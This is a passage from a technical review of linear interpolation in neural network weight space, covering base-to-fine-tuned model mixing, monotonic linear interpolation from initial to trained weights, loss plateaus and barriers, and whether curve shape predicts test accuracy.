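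In *Thinking at the Right Size*, Zhou, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) saw the same preference for the base end and changed the evaluation data to investigate it. They had compressed a base model into a smaller one and wanted to apply the same weight change to its instruction-tuned and reasoning variants. To see why this could work, they interpolated between the base and post-trained versions of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and between the compressed versions.

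There was no sharp barrier between the base and post-trained models, whether full-size or compressed. On the Pile, a large collection of general text, the loss rose towards the post-trained models. Zhou and colleagues explain that this text suits base models better. They then plotted the loss on two sets of worked answers to mathematics problems, one with long reasoning and one without, as well as the accuracy of the models' own answers. All the curves were smooth, but which model had the lower loss depended on the data.

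The smooth lines do not fully explain the method's results. The reused weight change worked well for instruction-tuned Qwen models and less reliably for Llama. A better indicator was the cosine similarity between the reused change and the one that compressing the variant separately would have produced, which was 0.73 for the instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B and 0.30 for Llama. Zhou and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

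### From fast answers to long reasoning

Interpolating between two post-trained models can also trade accuracy against answer length. In January 2026, *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* interpolated between a model that answers quickly (α = 0) and one that reasons at length (α = 1). The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics tests for two such pairs and, for the first pair, answer length as a share of the reasoning model's.

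| α | Accuracy, Qwen3-4B pair | Answer length, Qwen3-4B pair | Accuracy, Qwen2.5-7B pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.4% | 37.5% | 34.6% |
| 0.3 | 81.0% | 36% | 52.0% |
| 0.5 | 85.3% | 53% | 57.6% |
| 0.7 | 89.9% | 73% | 66.2% |
| 1 | 88.2% | 100% | 67.3% |

For the Qwen3 pair, the mixture at α = 0.7 was more accurate than the reasoning model, and its outputs were about a quarter shorter. As with CLIP, the fully fine-tuned model did worse than a mixture on both measures. For the Qwen2.5 pair, the reasoning model did slightly better than every mixture in the table.

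The small peak at α = 0.7 is uncertain. Part of it comes from the AIME competition, which has 30 problems a year, so the gain of 4.2 points on the 2024 problems is little more than one extra problem solved per attempt.

Some of the researchers' results are less regular than the smooth, monotonic trade-off they describe between accuracy and length. For the Qwen2.5 pair on the 2024 AIME problems, accuracy fell from 23.3% at α = 0.3 to 20.0% at α = 0.5, while the average answer grew from about 3,500 tokens to 15,300. The share of Qwen3 answers containing explicit reasoning also rose over a short range of α, from none at α = 0.3 to 64% at α = 0.5 and 100% at α = 0.7. Three mixtures are too few to show how abrupt this change was.

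The paper attributes the smooth behaviour to linear mode connectivity, but it infers this from a cosine similarity above 0.99 between the two models' layers and does not plot the loss. Wang's results weaken that inference because the small Llama model also had a similarity of at least 0.99 to its base model, yet the loss rose by 2.7 nats. Even if a hybrid endpoint caused that rise, similar weights did not guarantee that the mixed network worked.

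### Measuring what each end is for

A small calculation shows how much the choice of evaluation data matters. Suppose a base model is perfect on prose and a coding variant is perfect on code, and along the line between them the loss is α² on prose and (1 − α)² on code. If a share s of the evaluation data is prose, the average loss is

sα² + (1 − s)(1 − α)²

The loss is lowest at α = 1 − s, where s is the share of prose. The base model's loss is 1 − s and the variant's is s. With 90% prose, the base model's loss is 0.1, the variant's is 0.9, and the best mixture is at α = 0.1. With 90% code, the same two networks have losses of 0.9 and 0.1, and the best mixture is at α = 0.9.

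A plot should include at least one measure of each endpoint's training objective, with each measure as a separate curve. If they were averaged into one curve, the chosen mix of data would determine the result.

| Line | Measure suited to α = 0 | Measure suited to α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained to fine-tuned image classifier | Accuracy on varied, shifted images | Accuracy on held-out images like the fine-tuning data |
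| Base to instruction-tuned language model | Loss on general text | Score on an instruction-following test |
| General to coding model | Loss on prose | Share of programs that pass their tests |
| Fast-answering to reasoning model | Length of answers | Accuracy on hard problems |

If the two curves favour opposite ends of the line, the point of lowest loss or highest accuracy on each curve shows how far a user can move towards the end it favours before performance on the other goal gets worse.

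Comparing the curve at α = 0 and α = 1 with direct evaluations of the two original models also helps. A mismatch would reveal an endpoint that mixes parts of both models, which could otherwise be mistaken for a feature of the loss surface.

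## The line from an untrained to a trained network

The line between a base model and its variant connects two working networks. A line can instead run from a network's random starting weights, where it does no better than guessing, to its trained weights. If the training loss never rises along this line, the network shows monotonic linear interpolation.

Goodfellow and colleagues observed in 2014 that the loss did not rise along the line from an untrained to a trained network, and took this as a sign that neural networks are easy to train. Researchers have since found many networks for which the loss rises along the line, and others for which it hardly moves until the very end. Most of these networks trained without special difficulty.

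### The 2014 experiment

At the time, many researchers feared that training would get stuck in local minima, and had devised workarounds such as pretraining a network without labels. To look for such obstacles, Goodfellow and colleagues plotted the loss on the whole training set from start to finish for seven models that did well on standard benchmarks:

- fully connected MNIST classifiers with three types of hidden unit, the best of which misread about 78 of the 10,000 test digits
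- a convolutional network for CIFAR-10
- an MP-DBM (multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine), which learns to generate digits as well as to classify them
- an LSTM, a recurrent network for sequences, which learned from the Penn Treebank collection of text

The fully connected networks gave the cleanest curves. The loss was flat just after α = 0, fell along a nearly convex slope and levelled out before α = 1. Goodfellow and colleagues first used maxout units, which output the largest of several weighted sums and so always respond to changes in their weights. This might have made optimisation unusually simple, so they also tried ReLU and sigmoid units, which can stop responding, and the curves had the same shape. They argued that anyone who knew the right direction could train such a network with one coarse line search.

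The fine grids near the two endpoints revealed no obstacles in the MNIST network. Small obstacles might have appeared near α = 0, where hidden units that start out nearly interchangeable have to take on different roles. The surface might also have been rougher near α = 1, where the weights encode fully learned concepts.

Two other models had irregular curves. The convolutional network had a shallow barrier near the start of its line, possibly because its initial weights were too large. The MP-DBM had a second local minimum with a high loss partway along its line. Its initial weights were also very large, and SGD passed far from this minimum on its way to the solution.

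The two-weight toy model reproduces the typical shape. Its loss is (1 − w₁w₂)², which becomes (1 − α²)² on the line from the origin to the solution (1, 1). At α = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the loss is 1, 0.88, 0.56, 0.19 and 0. The curve starts flat because the origin is a saddle point, then falls all the way to the solution.

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded, with some reservations, that SGD succeeds because these tasks are "relatively easy to optimize". They had studied only networks that perform very well, and a long search for good settings may have selected problems that are easy for SGD. Very large networks may also be easier to fit than small ones. The study measured the total loss, while SGD uses the loss of one batch at a time, which could have obstacles of its own.

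### How training leaves the line

Because SGD does not follow the line, Goodfellow and colleagues also measured how far it strays. For each point θ(t) on the training path, the nearest point on the line has the coefficient

α(t) = (θ(t) − θ_A)·(θ_B − θ_A) / ‖θ_B − θ_A‖²

and the distance between the two is ‖θ(t) − θ(α(t))‖. For a maxout network on MNIST, they found that the line accounted for at least two-thirds of the length of the parameter vector throughout training.

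A plot of this distance against α(t) is a smooth arc. The arc is not evidence of the training path's shape, because a random walk of 1,000 steps gives the same arc in a space with enough dimensions. Only the height of the arc relative to the length of the parameter vector is informative.

To find out whether something kept SGD off the line, they measured the loss between each point on SGD's path and the nearest point on the line. They found no obstacle for the LSTM or most of the fully connected networks. The exception was the maxout network with adversarial training, which learns from images altered to fool it. A low but very steep wall confined SGD to a narrow canyon in that network's loss surface. The wall was not visible in the interpolation curve, because the loss fell smoothly along the straight line.

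Even so, they found no case in which a local minimum or a saddle point slowed SGD down. They suspected that the difficulty came instead from noisy small-batch gradients and a loss that is much steeper in some directions than in others.

They also plotted the loss over a random plane through a solution, as a control. The loss hardly varied on this plane, and the path of SGD looked erratic. The smooth descent is therefore specific to the direction from the starting point to the solution, and the loss hardly varies along most other directions.

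### The same test on larger networks

In 2020 Frankle repeated the experiment with a fully connected network on MNIST, VGG-16 and ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, and ResNet-50 on ImageNet, using three random seeds for each. The result on MNIST matched the 2014 result.

In the larger networks, by contrast, the test loss stayed close to its starting value along most of the line. It fell only near the trained end for VGG-16 and ResNet-20, and only in the last hundredth of the line for ResNet-50. The classification error stayed at the level of random guessing over the same stretch. The loss also rose slightly at about α = 0.6 for ResNet-20 and α = 0.99 for ResNet-50. Frankle still describes these curves as roughly monotonic, but they are not convex, and a coarse search along the line would probably stop before reaching the solution.

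Frankle's paper does not mention recomputing batch normalisation statistics, and outdated statistics can make an interpolated network look useless. They are unlikely to explain the plateau entirely, because a VGG-16 without batch normalisation also has one in the experiments described below.

Frankle then moved the starting point to later checkpoints and kept the final network as the other endpoint. On MNIST, the curve stayed convex until the network had nearly finished learning, then became flat. In the larger networks, a barrier appeared soon after training began and disappeared much later.

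| Network | Length of the run (iterations) | Barrier appears if the line starts at about | Barrier gone after about |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 62,560 | 16 | 8,000 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 62,560 | 16 | 2,000 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 112,590 | 256 | 50,000 |

Frankle offers two explanations. SGD may take a poor path early on that makes the rest of training harder than necessary. Or the line from the untrained network may be smooth simply because that network performs so badly.

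A small calculation supports the second explanation. Suppose that the mixtures in the middle of a line have a loss of 2.30, the same as uniform guessing among ten classes. If the line starts at an untrained network, whose loss is also about 2.30, the curve is flat there and shows no barrier. If it starts at a checkpoint with a loss of 1.00, the same mixtures have a loss 1.30 above the starting point. A missing barrier on a line from an untrained network is therefore weak evidence that the mixtures are any good.

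The point in training at which the barrier disappears also fits the experiments with shared early training. Copies of a ResNet-20 ended up connected if they had shared about the first 3% of training, and the barrier in Frankle's run disappeared at 2,000 iterations, which is 3% of that run. The match is looser for ResNet-50, where the barrier disappears at 20% of training for the copies and 44% for the checkpoints.

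### Networks whose loss rises along the line

Lucas and colleagues set out to measure how often monotonic linear interpolation fails. They call a line Δ-monotonic if

L(θ(α₂)) − L(θ(α₁)) < Δ

for every pair of positions with α₁ < α₂. The smallest Δ that works is, in effect, the height of the biggest climb on the way to the trained network. If the losses at five points are 2.3, 2.4, 2.5, 1.0 and 0.1, the biggest climb is 0.2, from the first point to the third. A monotonic line has no climb at all.

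The table shows the share of their fully connected classifiers whose training loss rose somewhere on the line, with the number of networks in brackets. It includes only networks that reached a training loss below 0.1 on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. A dash means that no network reached that loss. Adam is an optimiser that adjusts each parameter's step size to the recent size of that parameter's gradients.

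| Learning rate | SGD, batch norm | SGD, no batch norm | Adam, batch norm | Adam, no batch norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0% (20) | 0% (4) | 17% (24) | 0% (24) |
| 0.003 | 0% (24) | 0% (8) | 68% (22) | 20% (20) |
| 0.01 | 0% (24) | 0% (12) | 83% (24) | 0% (12) |
| 0.03 | 0% (24) | 0% (20) | 100% (24) | 0% (4) |
| 0.1 | 0% (24) | 20% (20) | 100% (16) | – |
| 0.3 | 17% (24) | 0% (12) | 100% (16) | – |
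| 1.0 | 83% (24) | 0% (4) | 100% (4) | – |
| 3.0 | 100% (16) | 0% (4) | – | – |

In total, the loss rose for about 99 of the 130 networks with Adam and batch normalisation, 40 of the 180 with SGD and batch normalisation, and 8 of the 144 without batch normalisation. Most of the rises in these small classifiers occurred when batch normalisation was combined with either Adam or a high learning rate. Lucas and colleagues recomputed the normalisation statistics at every point, so outdated statistics did not cause the rises.

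The same factors mattered for convolutional networks on small photographs. The smallest Δ averaged 0.016 for networks trained with SGD and 0.626 for those trained with Adam, and the Adam networks failed 3.2 times as often. Depth, width, activation function and regularisation made little difference in these tests.

However, initial weights mattered a great deal for ResNets. Among those trained on CIFAR-10 with SGD and batch normalisation, the loss rose along the line for 54%. This share fell to zero when the last scaling parameter in each residual block started at zero, so that each block at first passed its input straight through. With Adam, the same change lowered the share from 77% to 27%. On CIFAR-100, it lowered the shares from 45% with SGD and 62% with Adam to zero.

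In all the failures, the trained weights lie far from the initial ones. In one experiment, a fully connected MNIST network trained with SGD at learning rates up to 0.03 ended at a distance of 8 to 14 from its initial weights, and the loss fell monotonically along its line. When Lucas and colleagues switched to Adam after 2, 10 or 50 epochs, the distance grew to between 300 and 350, and the loss rose somewhere on every line. The timing of the switch made little difference.

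Adam differs from SGD in both the direction and the size of its steps, so they built two hybrids to separate the effects. Every line was monotonic with Adam's directions and SGD's step sizes, but none was with SGD's directions and Adam's step sizes, where the average distance was 382. Adam's long steps are therefore responsible for the non-monotonic lines. These results are hard to reconcile with the table, in which none of the 24 networks trained with Adam at the same rate of 0.001, also without batch normalisation, failed. Some other setting must differ, which is a reason not to treat these percentages as fixed properties of an optimiser.

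The loss can also fall steadily along the line when networks are trained with Adam. In *Visualizing the Loss Landscapes of Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard (2026) interpolated between the initial and trained weights of 60 runs, all using Adam with a learning rate of 0.001. Their networks learn to solve a differential equation, and the loss measures how badly the network's output violates the equation instead of comparing the output with data. They ran ten networks for each combination of two versions of this loss and three scales of initial weights, up to five times the usual size. The loss fell steadily in all 60 runs. This extends the pattern to a new kind of loss but not to large networks, since these had only two hidden layers of 20 units.

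Some tiny rises occur because training overshoots the minimum. Suppose the loss is θ²/2 for a single parameter that starts at −1, and noise causes training to stop at 0.1, slightly past the minimum at 0. The line from −1 to 0.1 crosses the minimum at α = 0.91, and the loss then rises to 0.005. Lucas and colleagues simulated a version with many parameters, and the loss rose near the end in about half of the runs. A lower learning rate makes the overshoot smaller, so a grid of 50 points is more likely to miss the rise. Strictly monotonic lines may therefore be rarer than the percentages suggest, and researchers should report both whether the loss rises and by how much.

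### Why a nearly straight path of outputs is enough

During interpolation the weights move in a straight line, but the network's outputs, which determine the loss, generally do not. If the outputs for an example moved straight to their target, the squared error would fall along the entire line. Lucas and colleagues proved that this also holds for a curved path of outputs, provided the path ends at the target and its direction turns by less than a right angle in total.

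They measure the turning with the Gauss length,

∫ ‖dv/dα‖ dα from α = 0 to α = 1

where v is the direction of travel, a vector of length 1. A straight path has a Gauss length of 0. Wiggles add up, so a path that turns left by 30 degrees and then right by 30 degrees has turned by 60.

The proof is short. Let z(α) be the outputs, z* the target, and take any two positions a < b. The outputs travel from z(a) to z(b), and later from z(b) to z*. If the total turning is less than a right angle, every direction in the first part makes an acute angle with every direction in the second. The dot product of the two displacements is then positive:

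(z(b) − z(a))·(z* − z(b)) > 0

The remaining displacements to the target at a and b are p = z* − z(a) and q = z* − z(b). The first displacement is p − q, so the inequality becomes (p − q)·q > 0, or p·q > ‖q‖². A dot product is never larger than the product of the lengths, so ‖p‖‖q‖ > ‖q‖² and therefore ‖p‖ > ‖q‖. The outputs are therefore closer to the target at b than at a, for any choice of the two positions.

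Lucas and colleagues compare this to walking inside a bowl. To gain height, a walker has to head at least 90 degrees away from the direction of the bottom, and then has to turn by at least 90 degrees to reach it. For example, if the target is (0, 0) and the start is (1, 0), a path through (1, 0.5) with its corner rounded off turns by about 117 degrees, and its distance from the target first grows from 1 to about 1.12.

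The converse of the theorem does not hold, because a path that spirals in towards the target turns many times while always getting closer. The theorem also assumes squared error on a single example and a network that reaches its target exactly, whereas the experiments mostly use cross-entropy averaged over a data set.

It still describes the experiments fairly well. In the MNIST runs with SGD, the average Gauss length was between 0.53 and 1.14 radians at learning rates up to 0.03, below the limit of 1.57. With Adam it was about 7. At a learning rate of 0.1, SGD's average was 2.9, above the limit, but the lines were still monotonic. Gauss length also rises with the distance between the endpoints. Distance explains about 62% of the variation in Gauss length among Fashion-MNIST classifiers on logarithmic scales, but only about 40% among ResNets.

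The theorem also explains the pattern in very wide networks. In the limit of infinite width, training with a small enough learning rate barely moves the weights, and the outputs are almost a linear function of the weights over such a short distance. Lucas and colleagues prove that the loss then falls along the line with high probability. The weights of practical networks move further, so this result explains why the pattern is common but does not guarantee it.

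### Why the loss stays flat for so long

The proofs about nearly straight outputs do not cover the long flat stretches that Frankle found. *Plateau in Monotonic Linear Interpolation* attributes these to the different rates at which weights and biases take effect along the line.

Take a network with L layers of ReLU units, initial weights close to zero, and a bias on the last layer only. At position α, every weight is about α times its final value. A ReLU layer passes such a factor on unchanged, so the factors from the L layers multiply, while the last bias gets only one:

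output at α ≈ α^L × (signal of the trained network) + α × (bias)

In a ten-layer network at α = 0.5, the signal from the picture has about 0.001 of its final strength, while the bias, which is the same for every picture, has half. Over most of the line, the network therefore assigns every picture to the class with the largest bias, so its error is 90% when the ten classes are equally common.

The length of this stretch follows from the same formula. Suppose the trained network's signal favours the correct class by S, and the bias favours some other class by G, with G smaller than S. The mixture gets the picture right once α^L S exceeds αG, which happens at

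α = (G/S)^(1/(L − 1))

For S = 10 and G = 1 this gives the following values.

| Layers | Position where the picture becomes correct |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.77 |
| 50 | 0.95 |

The loss plateaus for a related reason. While the signal is tiny and the biases are moderate, all the logits are small, so every class gets a probability of about 1/k and the loss stays near ln k. The loss would plateau even without biases, but the error would drop to its final level almost immediately, because the mixture's logits would be the trained network's logits times α^L.

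Experiments with a ten-layer fully connected network on MNIST and a VGG-16 without batch normalisation on CIFAR-100 agree with this split. Networks without biases had a much shorter error plateau than networks with them, but about the same loss curve. A second test kept the biases but multiplied the bias in layer h by α^h during interpolation, so that it grew in step with the signal. This also shortened the error plateau considerably and left the loss curve unchanged.

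The class that the network learns last ends up with the largest bias, even though the biases start at zero and the classes are equally common. The gradient for a class's bias is the average probability that the network gives the class minus the class's frequency. With ten classes, the first one that the network learns gets a probability near 1 on its own examples and still about 0.1 on the examples of the other nine. Its average probability is then about (1 + 9 × 0.1)/10 = 0.19, which is above its frequency of 0.1, so its bias falls. Each of the other classes averages about (9 × 0.1)/10 = 0.09, so their biases rise.

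The paper proves this in a simplified model. In practice, the order matched for networks trained to distinguish two or three MNIST digits, but the paper reports that it sometimes fails with more classes, probably because the classes share features.

The same experiments weaken the idea that a smooth curve means the data set is easy to optimise, as Frankle had suggested for MNIST, where the curve was convex. The plateau grew longer on MNIST too when the networks were deeper, or when the initial weights were scaled down so that the output was 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001 of its usual size. Training succeeded in every case.

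### Networks without interchangeable units

Lim and colleagues tested whether the redundancy in a network's parameters affects these lines. They trained 300 small ResNets of each of three kinds on CIFAR-10, with randomly drawn settings, and evaluated 25 points on each line. The first kind was standard, and the second used an activation function that mixes the signals of different units through a fixed random matrix, so that swapping units changes the output. The third kept some weights fixed at random values, a change that also lowered barriers between independently trained networks.

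Their Δ is the largest rise between neighbouring points on the grid. If the loss climbs over several steps, this is smaller than the Δ that Lucas and colleagues use. In the five-point example above, it would be 0.1 instead of 0.2. It is negative if the loss falls at every step.

| Network | Monotonic lines | Average Δ | Points no higher than a straight line between the endpoint losses |
|---|---|---|---|
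| Standard | 26.3% | 0.079 | 82% |
| Mixing activation function | 87.3% | 0.004 | 98% |
| Fixed random weights | 100% | −0.027 | 100% |

The effect is large, but swapped units do not obviously explain it. The trained network's unit order comes from the start of the same run, so the two endpoints do not have unrelated orders. When Lucas and colleagues randomly reordered the units of one endpoint in fully connected MNIST networks, the loss along the lines remained monotonic.

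The fixed weights may also help because they have the same values at both endpoints, and Lim and colleagues made them much larger than typical initial weights. Part of each layer therefore keeps its full strength along the whole line, so the signal does not start near zero and grow as α^L. That would explain why these networks had no plateaus, but nobody has tested this effect separately from the removal of symmetry.

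### What is left of the 2014 claim

The observation holds for a narrower class of networks than Goodfellow and colleagues had in mind. In small networks, or networks trained with SGD at moderate learning rates, the loss usually falls along the line or rises only slightly. The "approximately convex" shape is rarer, since the loss of deep networks tends to plateau along the line. In Lim and colleagues' sample of ordinary small ResNets, the loss rose at some point along the line for almost three-quarters of the networks.

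The inference from the curve to easy training fails in both directions. *Plateau in Monotonic Linear Interpolation* constructs a function for each case. The hard one is

−T(x, x, x) + ‖x‖⁴ + z⁴

where T is a three-way table of numbers and T(x, x, x) sums its entries weighted by products of the components of x. Minimising this function includes the problem of finding the direction in which T is largest, which is NP-hard. Yet if the search starts at x = 0 with a large enough z, the function falls along a convex curve on the line to its minimum. The difficulty lies in finding the endpoint, and the line exists only after someone has found it.

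The easy function has two variables. With r for the distance from the origin and φ for the angle, it is

(1 − sin φ / 3)(r⁴ − 2r²)

This loss surface has a hill at the origin, surrounded by a circular valley of radius 1 that slopes down to the only minimum, at (0, −1). From a point just beside (0, 1), gradient descent follows the valley round to the minimum. The straight line between these two points goes over the hill, so the loss rises from about −0.67 to nearly 0 before it falls to −1.33.

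In real networks, the loss can also fall monotonically along the line when the network overfits completely. Lucas and colleagues replaced a share of the Fashion-MNIST labels with random ones, raising the share from 0% to 100% in steps of 2.5%. The loss fell steadily along the line whatever the share, even though nothing learned from random labels would carry over to new pictures. Lucas and colleagues also trained on as few as ten pictures, and the lines remained smooth and monotonic even for runs in which the loss jumped about during training.

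Their experiments with unrelated starting points show most clearly that the curve does not describe training. They drew 15 new random initialisations for one trained network and interpolated from each of them to the same solution. Training had never passed near any of these points, but the new curves were monotonic when the original was and had a rise when it did. In one case with a rise, they got monotonic curves to the same solution by using starting points from a scheme in which each residual block initially passes its input through.

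The shape of the curve thus depends on where the solution lies, how the starting weights are distributed, and how deep the network is. The curve establishes that at least one straight path of decreasing loss exists from a typical random start, which was not known before 2014. It does not measure how hard the solution was to find. It is also a poor guide to the solution's quality, since *What can linear interpolation of neural network loss landscapes tell us?* found that the curve's shape does not indicate changes in test accuracy. These tasks may well be easy for SGD, but the evidence for that is SGD's success on them rather than the shape of the curve.

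## Whether the shape of the line predicts test accuracy

Testing a trained network once is enough to find its accuracy, so the curve from the untrained network to the trained one isn't needed for that. But researchers have used smooth curves as evidence that a training method or a pretrained starting point leads to better solutions.

*What can linear interpolation of neural network loss landscapes tell us?*, by Tiffany Vlaar and Jonathan Frankle, is the most thorough test of this idea. They changed one part of a standard training setup at a time and recorded the shape of the curve and the finished network's test accuracy.

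The standard case is a ResNet-18 with batch normalisation, trained on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs using SGD with a batch size of 128 and a weight decay of 0.0005. The learning rate starts at 0.1 and drops tenfold after epochs 33 and 66. Most results are averages over ten runs. The curves show test loss, and a barrier is any stretch where it rises. In the standard case, the loss stays at the level of random guessing until close to the trained network, then drops.

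The table condenses the results, with the accuracies that Vlaar and Frankle give in the paper and on their conference poster.

| Change to the training | Shape of the curve | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Plateau | 92.2% |
| Pretraining on ImageNet | No barrier | 92.6% |
| Pretraining on random labels, no weight decay | Higher barrier | 89.7% (90.0% without pretraining) |
| Start from the top of a barrier, no weight decay | No barrier | 91.1% (90.0% from random weights) |
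| Trained or pretrained weights in all blocks but one | Varies | 89.9% to 92.8% |
| Random-label pretraining of one block | Barrier or none | Often worse |
| Half or a fifth of the training images | No barrier, or lower barriers in single blocks | 89%, 80% |
| No data augmentation | Lower barriers in single blocks | 85% |
| Weight decay of 0 or 0.00005 | Barrier in some runs only | 90.0%, 90.8% |
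| Weight decay of 0.0001 | No barrier | 91.3% |
| Weight decay of 0.001 | Plateau | 92.0% |
| Constant learning rate of 0.01 | Plateau or barrier | Better than with 0.1 or 0.001 |
| Constant learning rate of 0.1 or 0.001 | No barrier | Worse than with 0.01 |
| Lower learning rate in the blocks with barriers | No barrier in those blocks | 90.1% |
| Deeper ResNets | Higher barriers in single blocks | Better |
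| No batch normalisation | No barrier | Worse |
| Wider fully connected networks | No barrier | Often better |

### Where a smooth curve goes with better results

Two of the experiments on starting weights fit the intuition. With ImageNet pretraining, the loss fell steadily along the line, and test accuracy rose slightly for the ResNet-18 and from 70.4% to 77.3% for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100.

Pretraining on random labels had the opposite effect, raising the barrier and lowering test accuracy. Vlaar and Frankle first trained the network until it had memorised a random label for every image, then trained it on the real labels without weight decay.

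Both results are weaker than they look. The pretrained networks started with a learning rate of 0.001 instead of 0.1. A constant rate of 0.001 also gave a smooth curve from random weights, so the low rate may explain part of the smoothness. Accuracy was only 0.3 percentage points lower with random labels, which is less than the variation of about 0.4 points between runs from ordinary random weights.

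### Where it does not

Weight decay gives the clearest counterexample. With a weight decay of 0.0001, the loss fell steadily along the line in every run. At 0.0005, it stayed flat for most of the line, yet the networks were 0.9 points more accurate. Raising it further, to 0.001, left the plateau in place and lowered the accuracy slightly.

An easier training problem can make the curve smoother without improving test accuracy. When a network trains on only a fifth of the CIFAR-10 images, it has less to fit and the curve becomes smooth, but test accuracy falls to 80%. Deeper ResNets, by contrast, have higher barriers in single blocks but better accuracy.

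The curve can also change while test accuracy stays the same. Vlaar and Frankle trained fully connected networks with six hidden layers to separate two interleaved spirals of points. The curve had a barrier with 50 units per layer and none with 500, but networks of both widths classified every test point correctly.

The same trained network can have curves of different shapes, depending on where the line starts. The loss fell steadily along the line from the ImageNet weights to the network fine-tuned from them, but it had a plateau along the line from a new random initialization to the same fine-tuned network. Both lines end at the same network (α = 1) and therefore at the same test accuracy, so the difference in shape cannot reflect a difference in accuracy.

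### Why weight decay can lengthen the plateau

Tao, Li and Zhan (2024) help explain these results in *MLI Formula*. They replaced the untrained endpoint with unrelated random weights, as Lucas and colleagues had, and also with a constant and with zeros. Each time, the test error still fell steadily towards the trained network. They conclude that the shape of the curve depends on how the trained network responds to noise and to having its weights shrunk, regardless of the path training took to reach it.

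Tao and colleagues treat a point on the line as the trained network scaled down by α, plus noise from the untrained weights scaled by (1 − α). Shrinking a network with batch normalisation hardly changes its predictions, because each normalisation layer undoes the change of scale, provided its statistics are up to date. In this account, the noise causes most of the increase in error. When they scaled up the untrained weights and kept the trained ones unchanged, the plateau in the test error grew longer.

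A rough calculation shows why the relative size matters. Let δ be the typical size of an untrained weight divided by the typical size of a trained one. The trained part of the mixture is larger than the untrained part when α > (1 − α)δ, which means

α > δ / (1 + δ)

| δ | Position where the trained part becomes larger |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.80 |

Strong weight decay shrinks the trained weights, which raises δ and so should lengthen the plateau. It can also improve test accuracy for reasons unrelated to the size of the untrained weights. This would explain why Vlaar and Frankle's best weight decay came with a long plateau, although neither group tested this explanation.

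### Restarting from the top of a barrier

If a barrier were a bad region of the loss surface, a network that started training there should do badly. Vlaar and Frankle tested this on the runs without weight decay that had a barrier. They took the mixture at the barrier's highest point and trained it again as if it were a new network. They also trained from the mixtures five steps to either side on a 50-step grid.

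| Starting point | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 99.44% | 90.01% |
| Before the barrier | 99.80% | 91.05% |
| Top of the barrier | 99.86% | 91.12% |
| After the barrier | 99.88% | 90.85% |

The mixture of the two networks' weights at the top of the barrier had a higher loss than random weights, but training from it was faster and reached higher accuracy than training from random weights. There was no barrier on the line from the mixture to the new solution reached by training.

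The points on either side of the top of the barrier did about as well as the top itself. All three mixtures probably gained because they contain part of an already trained network. They also benefit from two training runs instead of one, so a fairer comparison would train the random start for twice as long. Still, the experiment shows that a high loss at some point on the line is no reason to expect a poor result when training starts there.

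### Interpolating one block at a time

The whole-network curve of the standard ResNet-18 is a plateau followed by a drop, but interpolating one convolutional block at a time gives a steady fall in loss for some blocks and a high barrier for others. The block curves also respond to changes that barely affect the whole-network curve, such as removing data augmentation.

Vlaar and Frankle then tested whether layers with barriers need to be trained differently. In the table, "barrier layers" are layers whose own curve has a barrier.

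| Setting | ResNet-18 | VGG-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate starts at 0.1 everywhere | 92.2% | 91.9% |
| 0.1 in barrier layers, 0.01 in the others | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| 0.01 in barrier layers, 0.1 in the others | 90.1% | 90.4% |
| 0.01 everywhere | 90.3% | 90.9% |
| Weight decay in barrier layers only | 91.5% | 91.8% |
| Weight decay in the other layers only | 90.1% | 90.2% |
| No weight decay | 90.1% | 90.4% |

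A low learning rate removed the barriers from these layers but lowered the ResNet's accuracy by 2.1 points. A low rate in the other layers lowered it by only 0.4. Here the barriers occur in layers that benefit from a high learning rate, so removing them is the wrong goal.

The barrier layers probably also contain more than half of the weights in both networks, so the experiment may partly measure how much of the network each setting affects. Narrowing layers gave a less consistent result. In the VGG-11, halving the width of the layers without barriers lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, and narrowing a single barrier layer lowered it by 0.4. The pattern did not hold in the ResNet-18, and Vlaar and Frankle advise caution in using barriers to decide which layers to shrink.

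Starting with some pretrained layers and some random ones often gave lower test accuracy than starting with entirely random weights. When every block except the fourth started from weights already trained on CIFAR-10, the retrained network reached 91.0%, compared with 92.2% from an entirely random start. With ImageNet weights, resetting the fourth block to random weights gave 92.8%, the highest in the group, but resetting either of the first two gave about 90%. The changes in accuracy did not follow the changes in the shape of the interpolation curve.

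The fourth block was also unusual when Vlaar and Frankle pretrained only one block on random labels, because pretraining it slightly improved accuracy. Without weight decay, its curve fell steadily while the curves for the other blocks had barriers, so the smoother curve belonged to the more accurate network. With a weight decay of 0.0005, its curve had a barrier while the others had plateaus.

Some of these barriers may be artefacts of batch normalisation. Vlaar and Frankle interpolated only the stored means and variances of one block, and these seemed to account for most of the shape of the block's curve. When Tao and colleagues repeated Frankle's checkpoint experiment with a VGG-16 and a ResNet-20, recomputing the means and variances removed the barriers in test error.

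This casts doubt on the shapes in the first table but not on the accuracies, which come from the finished networks. Lucas and colleagues, who did recompute the statistics, also found no clear link between monotonic curves and test accuracy. Their networks with monotonic curves averaged 97.14% on MNIST and 76.99% on CIFAR-10, compared with 96.94% and 75.83% for the rest.

### Distance travelled and barriers

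Lucas and colleagues proposed that barriers appear when training moves the weights far from where they started. In their fully connected classifiers, autoencoders and ResNets, the rise in loss was generally larger when the weights had moved farther. The curves were always monotonic for fully connected classifiers whose weights had moved only a short way.

Vlaar and Frankle tested the idea with three constant learning rates. They measured the distance between the untrained network A and the trained network B relative to the size of the initial weights, ‖θ_B − θ_A‖ / ‖θ_A‖.

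| Learning rate | Distance | Loss along the line |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.03 | Falls steadily |
| 0.01 | 0.88 | Does not fall steadily |
| 0.001 | 0.22 | Falls steadily |

The middle of the three learning rates gave both the irregular curve and the best test accuracy. If distance alone decided the shape, the network trained at a learning rate of 0.1 should have had the barrier.

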